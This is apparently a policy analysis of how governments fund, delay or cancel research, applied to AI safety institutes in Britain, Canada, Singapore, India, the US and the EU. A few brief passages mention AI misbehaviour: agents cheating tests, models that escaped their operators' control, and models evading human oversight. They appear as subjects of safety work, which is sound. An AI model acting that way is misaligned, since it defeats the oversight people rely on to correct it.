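### The Sedley inquiry

In Britain, Stephen Sedley, a retired appeal judge, investigated how government departments handle research that they commission from outsiders. The campaign group Sense about Science, of which he was a trustee, commissioned the inquiry, according to Times Higher Education's *Publish research promptly, not when it suits you, ministers told* (2016). Sedley's *Missing Evidence* (2016) drew on interviews, written submissions, press reports and freedom of information requests. He treated delay as a problem in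 itself because research published after a decision cannot inform the debate about it.

He first tried to find out how much research the government had commissioned and how much it had published. Only four of 24 departments, along with two agencies, supplied full lists. Ten departments, including the Cabinet Office, which is now responsible for AISI, said it would cost too much to compile the information.

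Sedley lacked complete records and examined nine disputed cases, most of them already reported in the press. In one, the environment department held back a study of food banks for eight months, according to the study's authors. A minister had argued that people were using food banks more because there were more of them. The study pointed instead to sudden financial crises, often connected with changes to benefits. The department blamed peer review for the delay, but the authors said the first review was positive and officials then raised policy concerns. Their contract appeared to let the department block publication without giving a reason.

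A second case involved an agreement on timing rather than a veto. In March 2013 researchers at the University of Sheffield gave the government a draft study of minimum alcohol pricing. They estimated that a minimum price of 45p a unit would eventually prevent about 625 deaths a year, compared with 15 for a ban on selling alcohol below cost. The study came out in July, on the day ministers rejected the minimum price and chose the ban. The researchers said nobody had gagged them, because they had agreed at the start to publish alongside the government's decision. But this timing meant the public could not use the study to argue against the decision before ministers made it.

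Researchers at the University of Bristol published their report on marriage visas independently in 2007 after the Home Office declined to publish it. The report argued against raising the minimum age for these visas from 18 to 21, which the home secretary wanted to do. She said that she and two reviewers had found unsupported statements and sampling bias in the first draft, which the researchers revised before publishing. She raised the age anyway, and in 2011 the Supreme Court ruled against her because she lacked robust evidence that the change would deter forced marriages.

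Sedley found no recent evidence that departments had suppressed research indefinitely, and he thought they probably published most of it without undue delay. But he found good evidence that they had delayed some studies for political reasons. He couldn't show how often this happened, because he worked from cases that had already caused a row. England's chief medical officer told him that clearer rules had largely solved the problem. In *Cock-up, not conspiracy, conceals evidence for policy*, written for the Institute for Government, a British think tank, Rutter blames disorganisation for much of what Sedley found.

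Some delays have causes other than disorganisation. Fiona Fox, who runs the Science Media Centre, told Sedley about "the Grid", the schedule that special advisers in Number 10 use to control government announcements. She said a 200-page report on mental health was delayed because two pages linking depression to the recession would have clashed with a speech on the economy. AISI is now part of the Prime Minister's department, where such a clash would be easy to notice.

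The economist Jonathan Portes warned the inquiry that ministers would commission less independent research if they could not control when it appeared. Sedley replied that departments with public registers of research were among the most active in commissioning it, and he recommended a single register for the whole government. Asked about this in the House of Lords in June 2017, ministers said departments could already publish on the government's website (Hansard, 2017). Because publishing there is optional, readers cannot tell from the website which studies are missing.

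### How company pressure differs

The best evidence on company funding comes from medicine, where researchers can compare company-funded studies with others rather than rely on people's recollections. A 2017 Cochrane review led by Andreas Lundh found that drug and device studies with company sponsors reported favourable results 27% more often than other studies, and favourable conclusions 34% more often.

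Erick Turner and colleagues showed in 2008 how companies can distort the published record. They checked how medical journals had presented 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US drug regulator. The regulator had judged 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of these were published. Among the other 36 trials, 22 went unpublished and 11 were published in a form that made the result look positive. A doctor who read only the journals would have thought that almost every trial had succeeded.

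A company usually wants every study to produce a good result for its product. It can often secure one before anyone collects data, for example by comparing its drug with a low dose of a rival's. An academic who joins such a trial later may never feel any pressure, which could be another reason authors with company funding reported none to McCrabb's team.

The findings a government wants depend on its policy at the time. The Home Office would have welcomed the Bristol report if it had reached the opposite conclusion, and the Sheffield findings would have suited ministers a year earlier, when they still supported a minimum price. Timing also matters more to ministers than to companies, because a study does ministers less harm if it appears after the announcement or the election. A short delay is less useful to a company unless it has a launch or a regulator's decision coming up.

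Government pressure is harder to measure than company pressure. Dozens of trials may test one type of drug, so a bias shows up when their results are combined. Most government policies get one official evaluation, if any, and nobody can compare it with what an independent funder would have published. The evidence of interference by companies is therefore stronger, but that does not prove that companies interfere more.

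The same safeguards may work against pressure from both companies and governments. Medical journal editors had already opposed contracts that let drug companies block publication, and in 2008 Holman argued that governments should not have a veto either. He proposed giving agencies 30 to 60 days to comment on a draft, which might improve the paper and would give officials time to prepare a response.

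### Cancelled grants in the United States

The American government has recently cancelled research grants, a blunter method than delay or editing. In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and other topics he opposed, and agencies then cancelled grants by form letter. The administration ended $2 billion of grants to University of California professors alone, according to LAist's *White House admits it used keywords* (2026).

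Six of the university's researchers, led by the physician Neeta Thakur, sued in June 2025. Later that month Judge Rita Lin ordered the National Science Foundation, the National Endowment for the Humanities and the Environmental Protection Agency to restore the grants. She found in *Thakur v. Trump* (Northern District of California, 2025) that the cuts would probably cause layoffs, interrupt students' education, damage careers and suppress protected speech.

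The researchers say that agencies chose which grants to cancel by searching for words such as "diversity" and "climate change", while the government says it ended grants that no longer fitted its priorities. If the researchers are right, officials could have cancelled a study without knowing what it had found. Scientists can't avoid that kind of pressure by softening their conclusions, but they can avoid the words, or the subject, in their next application.

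On 7 August 2025 Trump signed the order Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking. Each agency must designate a senior political appointee to review grants before it advertises them and again before it awards them. Government Executive (2025) reported that in the order Trump accused agencies of paying for "unfocused research of marginal social utility", and that federal grant staff feared political interference.

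The order also tells agencies to add a term to discretionary grants that lets them stop paying immediately if a project no longer supports their priorities or "the national interest". The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Grant Slam* (2025) points out that by requiring this term, the administration effectively concedes that most existing grants did not allow such cancellations.

The courts have since given researchers some protection:

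- **The University of California case.** On 26 May 2026 an appeals court ruled that the agencies had probably violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech, by ending grants because of the views they seemed to express. The judges reversed the part of Lin's order that rested on the use of form letters, as the Ninth Circuit's *Thakur v. Trump* (2026) sets out. Those claims, they said, belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which handles disputes over government money.
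- **The Supreme Court.** On 16 November it declined to hear the government's appeal. No justice publicly dissented, according to The Dispute Index's *Supreme Court turns away Trump appeal on UC research grant cuts* (2026). Zinshteyn (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court rejects Trump’s effort to impose DEI policies*, puts the grants that the government must restore at roughly a billion dollars.
- **Changing the terms afterwards.** In July 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts ruled that the government cannot rewrite the terms of an existing grant to justify cancelling it, according to Law360's *Judge Says OMB Can't Change Grant Terms After Award*. In November a Massachusetts judge refused to suspend her judgment that the president's current priorities are not enough to end a grant already awarded, as Law360's *Mass. Judge Nixes Feds' Bid To Stay Grant Termination Ruling* reports.
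- **Medical research.** In June 2025 another judge called hundreds of cancellations by the National Institutes of Health (NIH) "void and illegal", according to Waldman (2025), in *Federal Judge Deems Trump Administration’s Termination of NIH Grants Illegal*. Two months later the Supreme Court let the NIH withhold the money while the case continued. Researchers filed a new class action in September 2026. Four of the 17 plaintiffs in the ACLU's *Salles v. National Institutes of Health* (2026) are suing under pseudonyms, which suggests that they fear the consequences of complaining openly.

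These victories are limited because the ruling is still preliminary and the Supreme Court declined the case without endorsing the appeals court's reasoning. In its petition, *Trump v. Thakur*, the Department of Justice asked whether the First Amendment prevents officials from considering the viewpoints that research furthers. The department is right that a funder must prefer some projects to others, but it is harder to justify withdrawing money because a new administration dislikes the apparent viewpoint of a project that has already passed review.

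The Massachusetts rulings may also offer little help to researchers who accept a grant that includes the new termination term. Even researchers who win in court can't get back the months they lost. A doctoral student who left when the money stopped may have started another career by the time a judge restores it.

### Which findings apply to AI

Sedley's evidence on commissioned research applies most directly to work that a government institute controls. AISI decides when to publish its own test results, so officials could delay an awkward result without disputing its accuracy. The original NIST consortium agreement created a similar risk for universities because it made members wait for NIST to publish. Delay would do more harm in AI than in most of Sedley's cases. A study of food banks is still relevant eight months later, but by then a company may have replaced the AI model that a study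 tested.

AISI's grant-holders are in a better position than the food bank researchers because they own their results and do not need approval to publish, but they have less protection against losing their funding. DSIT's template already lets the government end a grant without giving a reason, much like the term that Trump's order introduced, but it requires notice. The American rulings would not bind a British court, so a grant-holder in Britain would have to rely on her contract and British law.

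The older surveys are less informative about unpaid consortium members, who have no grant to lose. But the Australian agencies that controlled health data could pressure academics without paying them. A government AI institute could do the same by controlling access to unreleased models, unpublished tests or places in a working group. NIST's rules on public statements already bind unpaid members.

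The survey percentages come from health trials in many countries, so they are a poor guide to a single British AI programme such as the Alignment Project, where a rate of 18% would mean pressure on about 11 of the 60 grants. Most of the researchers who described pressure did so in answer to a survey, often years later, so the lack of public complaints from AISI's grant-holders is little evidence either way.

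Company pressure and government pressure are also harder to distinguish in AI than in medicine. A health department has no particular reason to want one company's drug to pass a trial, but a government with a stake in its AI industry may want both a favourable result for the product and a convenient publication date.

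## Arrangements that put more distance between researchers and ministers

In Britain, AISI tests models, sets research priorities and strongly influences who wins its grants, and its parent department can end those grants. Other governments have given some of these powers to a research charity, a university or a panel of outside experts. Only Canada's design comes close to an arm's length arrangement, in which the government pays but another body chooses the projects and manages the researchers.

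| Design | Who holds the money | Who chooses the work | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada: grants through CIFAR, a research charity | CIFAR, from a federal award | CIFAR, with its research council and outside experts | The government, by not renewing the award |
| Singapore: an institute based at a university | A university centre, from two state funders | The centre and a government agency together | The funders, whose five-year grant began in October 2022 |
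| India: a central hub with partner "cells" | The government's AI programme | The hub, for its partners' work | The hub, which can change each partner's tasks |
| United States: a centre at Carnegie Mellon | The university, from a NIST grant | University researchers, within NIST's priorities | NIST, by not renewing a two-year grant |
| European Union: a panel of experts | The European Commission | The Commission, though the panel can start some work itself | EU lawmakers for the panel, the Commission for individual members |

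### Canada's research charity

Canada founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 and divided its research into two streams. Under the plan set out in *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (Government of Canada, 2024), CIFAR funds studies that academics propose, and the National Research Council, a federal research agency, runs projects on government priorities such as cybersecurity.

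This division lets ministers commission urgent work without taking over the academics' programme. The federal stream had started 13 projects by late 2025, including work on deepfake detection and autonomous agents, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025). The institute's initial budget was C$50 million over five years. CIFAR received C$27 million to run its programme, according to Davidson's *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (2026).

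CIFAR has since announced 24 projects. The first ten received C$100,000 each for one year, enough for up to two postdoctoral researchers (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*). In November 2025, CIFAR added two larger collaborations, one on AI-generated material in the justice system and the other on AI models' bias against minority dialects. In February 2026, it added four alignment projects at C$165,000 each for one year, with a possible second, as its part of the Alignment Project that AISI leads (CIFAR, 2026). In March, it announced eight projects in the social sciences and humanities (Davidson, 2026, *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety*).

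CIFAR's *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety* (2025) gave applicants the weight of each scoring criterion: 35% for the likely effect on society, 25% for originality, 15% each for the applicants' record and the project's feasibility, and 10% for the mix of disciplines. CIFAR's research council and outside experts scored the applications. Grants were worth up to C$70,000 a year for up to two years, and the lead researcher had to hold a faculty post at a Canadian university.

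The call also gave academics a wide choice of questions. It covered the balance of power between industry and government and the history of "safety" as an idea, so applicants could question the assumptions behind the programme. It also covered how AI might change the "meaning and availability of work", so the sociologist interested in warehouse shifts, who had no obvious place in the Alignment Project, could have applied.

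CIFAR's independence has limits. Each proposal had to explain how it addressed the government institute's priorities. According to CIFAR, the research council that judges proposals includes representatives of the National Research Council, so a federal agency helps judge proposals in the academics' stream too. Lowey (2025) reported in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* that the programme would at first leave out the risk of human extinction from AI and would not fund research on environmental effects. Lowey's account came from the programme's academic co-directors, so they, rather than a minister, may have chosen these exclusions.

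One of the funded projects, at the Vector Institute in Toronto, tested the reliability and accuracy of 11 leading models. A charity can pay for this kind of outside assessment without consulting the developers. CIFAR's call offered money for computing, up to 20% of a project's costs, but no access to unreleased models.

The Canadian institute was still operating in October 2026, when Canada and Britain agreed to explore staff exchanges and coordinated testing (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security*, 2026). In June the government had pledged C$50 million for the institute in its new AI strategy (McLauchlan, *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*, 2026). That matches the institute's original budget, but it is not clear whether the money is new or how much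 of it will reach CIFAR.

### University institutes in Singapore and India

Singapore's designated AI safety institute is the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University (NTU). It works with the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a state agency that sets basic policy and represents the institute abroad. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us* calls IMDA the "overall government agency" for the institute and says the agency also helps drive the technical work.

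IMDA also funds the centre, together with the National Research Foundation. Their S$50 million grant runs for five years from October 2022, according to the Digital Trust Centre's *About Us*, so it predates the institute and will end in 2027 unless renewed. The money also covers other "trust technologies" and help for companies that want to use them. The share for AI safety is not public.

The centre has done a good deal of testing with other countries' institutes. It worked with Canada's institute to test whether AI models judge answers consistently across languages, and with South Korea's to test whether agents leak data during routine tasks. It also lists projects at NTU, the National University of Singapore and the state research agency A*STAR, including one on testing AI systems for prejudice and repairing them.

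Being based at a university doesn't make this arrangement more independent than AISI's grants. Academics in Singapore have a permanent role in the testing, as few British academics do, but their funder is also their technical partner and the government's policymaker. One of the centre's aims is to help industry adopt digital technology, so neither it nor IMDA would welcome a finding that discouraged companies from using AI.

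India chose a central institute that works with universities, companies and other partners, in a plan set out by the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser. In 2025 IndiaAI, the government's AI programme, invited institutions to become partners. The deadline was 9 June, according to fundsforNGOs, a website that lists grants. Each partner would open an "IndiaAI Safety Institute Cell". The central institute would assign each cell's work, taking account of the partner's expertise and the subjects it offered to cover, and expected to change the assignments as needs changed.

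The hub therefore spreads the work across the country but still makes most of the decisions. If a cell found a serious fault in a government AI system, the hub could move the cell to other work the following month. It is not clear how many cells have opened.

India also runs open competitions in which academics propose their own projects. According to the government's Press Information Bureau (2025), one round that began in December 2024 attracted more than 400 proposals, and the programme chose five with advice from a committee drawn from several sectors. The success rate was about 1%, compared with 7% for the Alignment Project. The winning projects included bias audits, which NIST had by then dropped from the skills it wanted in its consortium.

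### The centres that NIST pays for

The US government can also fund a university centre directly. In September 2024 NIST awarded Carnegie Mellon University $6 million for an AI measurement research centre on its Pittsburgh campus. The centre's work had to align with NIST's priorities, which then included fairness, transparency and privacy as well as security.

The centre has published freely, as far as outsiders can tell. Carnegie Mellon University lists 14 papers for 2026. One describes how to strengthen tests of AI agents by having one system look for ways to cheat and another close the loopholes. The original NIST consortium would have made its members wait to publish similar work. Another paper examines how AI models adapt stories to different cultures, so the centre's researchers have kept studying social questions since NIST changed the consortium's priorities.

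The centre's main weakness is its funding. *CMU/NIST AI Measurement Science & Engineering Cooperative Research Center*, an entry in HigherGov's database of federal awards, shows a grant that ran from 1 October 2024 to 1 October 2026, funded entirely by the federal government. The entry dates from October 2024, so it would not show an extension. The centre was still active on 7 October 2026, when it published a policy memo. A two-year grant is shorter than most doctorates, and NIST can decline to renew it if it is displeased with the centre.

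A university centre can also have ties to AI companies. According to Carnegie Mellon University, Zico Kolter, who heads its machine learning department and appears in the centre's news, also sits on OpenAI's board. There is no sign that this has affected the centre's work, but a test of an OpenAI model would be more convincing if he had no part in it.

NIST launched its newer centres through a $20 million project with MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the federal government, according to *NIST and MITRE Stand Up $20M AI Centers for Manufacturing and Cyber* (Almeida, 2026). One centre covers manufacturing and the other protects critical infrastructure from AI-enabled attacks. In August, NIST (2026) said it would use its centres in those two fields for the Genesis Mission, a national programme to speed up science with AI. These projects give universities no independent role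 in testing frontier models.

### The European Union's scientific panel

The EU's AI Act requires independence of the experts on its scientific panel, which advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The Commission appointed 60 members on 1 June 2026, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Most work at universities. The members chose Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as their nominee for chair and held a special meeting on 9 October about models that had escaped their operators' control, according to the Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*.

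The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) gives members renewable two-year terms. It bars them from working for an AI provider or having a contract with one that could affect their independence, and it requires the Commission to publish their declarations of interest. These restrictions are stricter than anything in AISI's published grant terms, which do not stop a grant-holder from also taking money from OpenAI.

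The rules are weaker on independence from the Commission. The Commission selects the members, decides who works on each task and can decline to renew anyone's term. It can dismiss a member during a term for breaching duties such as independence or confidentiality, but the regulation does not list an unwelcome opinion as a ground for dismissal. An academic on the panel therefore has more security than an AISI grant-holder.

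The panel's most important power is to issue a "qualified alert", a formal warning that a model may pose a serious risk. Members can prepare one without being asked. A majority of the panel, 31 members if all 60 seats are filled, must approve it. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act on the complete alert or close it. The Commission pays members only for tasks the AI Office has requested, so a professor who drafts an alert on her own initiative is not paid for it.

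Members can also ask for a developer's internal documents, but this is harder. The member leading a task needs the support of a third of the panel and must show that she cannot finish the work without the documents. The AI Office can refuse if it thinks the request is unnecessary or disproportionate, but it must give reasons. If it agrees, only the members working on that task can see the documents, and they may not disclose confidential material.

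The Commission must publish the panel's opinions "without undue delay", but it can withhold trade secrets and anything that would reveal the "strategic interests of the Union". The second exception is less clearly defined and could cover almost any finding that embarrassed the EU's own AI industry. The AI Office helps run the secretariat that decides what to publish.

The panel also took a long time to set up. According to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*, the Commission planned in July 2025 to rely on the panel's alerts from that August until the Commission gained its full investigative powers a year later. It did not appoint anyone to the panel until ten of those 12 months had passed.

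### Protecting researchers' money and publications

Britain and the United States could copy parts of these designs without replacing their institutes. The simplest step would be to move AISI's grants to a body like CIFAR or to UKRI, which already works under the Haldane principle. AISI could still advise on which problems matter, as the Canadian institute does, but its staff would no longer choose the projects. This would mostly protect researchers' freedom to choose their questions. The objection is that project selection would lose AISI's expertise and academics further from the institute would produce less work it could use.

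A statutory basis would protect both institutes from sudden abolition, but neither had one at the start. In an analysis summarised by The EU AI Act Newsletter, Farrell notes that AISI took only six days to publish tests of hacking ability in response to Anthropic's Mythos model but still depended on companies' goodwill. Farrell recommends combining British technical skill with the EU's legal powers.

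Such a law would help researchers survive the loss of a sponsor. If it included powers over developers, it would also help them get access to models. The strongest objection to such powers comes from the Tony Blair Institute, which argues that AISI would lose trust. A law also takes years to pass and could make today's priorities hard to change. It would do little for an academic on a grant unless it also barred ministers from directing or delaying research findings.

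Academics on loan and members of joint projects would benefit most from a guaranteed right to publish after a fixed delay. Holman, for example, proposes 30 to 60 days for comment, with no veto. Consortium members would know when they could publish, instead of facing an open-ended wait. AISI's grant-holders should refuse such a rule, because they can already publish immediately.

The obvious objection is security, because instructions for defeating a model's safeguards are no safer after 60 days than on the first day. An exception for dangerous details would deal with most such cases if someone outside the institute had to approve each use and give written reasons. A vague exception like the EU's "strategic interests" would let officials withhold the findings the rule was meant to protect.

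Funding from several sources protects researchers' freedom to criticise a sponsor and helps their work survive if one withdraws. AISI has already tried this in the Alignment Project. Canada's contribution, made through CIFAR, is a good model because CIFAR is neither an AI developer nor part of the British government. But each extra funder adds paperwork and may have its own interests, and a project that depends on three AI companies is hardly independent of the industry. Britain would also have to give up or narrow its power to refuse outside money for projects it funds.

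Longer grants that officials cannot end at will would protect junior researchers in particular. Kypri got his funder to drop its termination clause. None of the designs abroad offers individual academics much more than that, since CIFAR's recent grants last one or two years and Carnegie Mellon's award was for two years.

Long grants would give governments less flexibility in a field that changes every few months. A five-year grant could still be funding research in 2031 on a kind of model that companies stopped using in 2027. A better contract would let the government stop a project only for listed reasons, such as fraud or failure to do the work, and would pay salaries through a reasonable notice period. The EU already applies a similar rule to its panel members.

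Sedley's proposed register of government research could cover AISI and CAISI too. For each study, the institute would record when it began, when the researchers delivered their results, when they were published, and any changes officials requested. This would protect the freedom to publish, because journalists and MPs could see an unexplained eight-month gap between delivery and publication. It would also help academics who did not want to complain in public.

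Besides Portes's worry that ministers would commission less research, the register poses a security problem, because an attacker could learn even from a study's title which weakness the government was worried about. The register could list sensitive studies by number and date, without a title. To be reliable, it would have to list each study before anyone knew the results, so that an institute couldn't leave out studies with awkward findings.

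### Compulsory testing and access for universities

Several proposals in 2026 would replace voluntary access to frontier models with a legal duty to provide it. In Britain, a regulator proposed by the Ada Lovelace Institute would enforce that duty. Farrell wants more third-party evaluations and a stronger scientific panel in Europe.

These proposals would make testers less dependent on companies' goodwill, but would not by themselves give universities a right to test. Under the British proposal, the regulator would hold that power, and a university would take part only if the regulator hired it. The European Commission already hires outside specialists. It chose METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and others to help its regulators spot signs that models could evade human oversight, according to The Irish Times (2026).

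Under EU rules, the Commission can appoint a member of the scientific panel to evaluate a model on its behalf, so a professor on the panel could examine a system with legal authority. She would act as an individual, bound by confidentiality, and could not hand the work to her laboratory or a doctoral student, because members may not delegate their responsibilities.

In the United States, Carnegie Mellon's centre proposed a national network of accredited testing sites in its October memo. University laboratories would be natural candidates for accreditation, which could give them direct access to models without requiring their staff to join a government team. The network would also let sites check each other's results. If the sites could design their own tests, the arrangement would protect their freedom to choose methods as well as their access.

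The main objection to direct access is the risk of theft, or of an accident like AISI's in July 2026. Secure facilities would reduce that risk but would be expensive, so a few rich universities might end up doing most of the testing. The government would also gain a new form of influence if it accredited the facilities, because a laboratory that had spent millions of dollars on a secure site would badly need to keep its licence. An independent accreditor with published standards and a right of appeal would reduce that influence.
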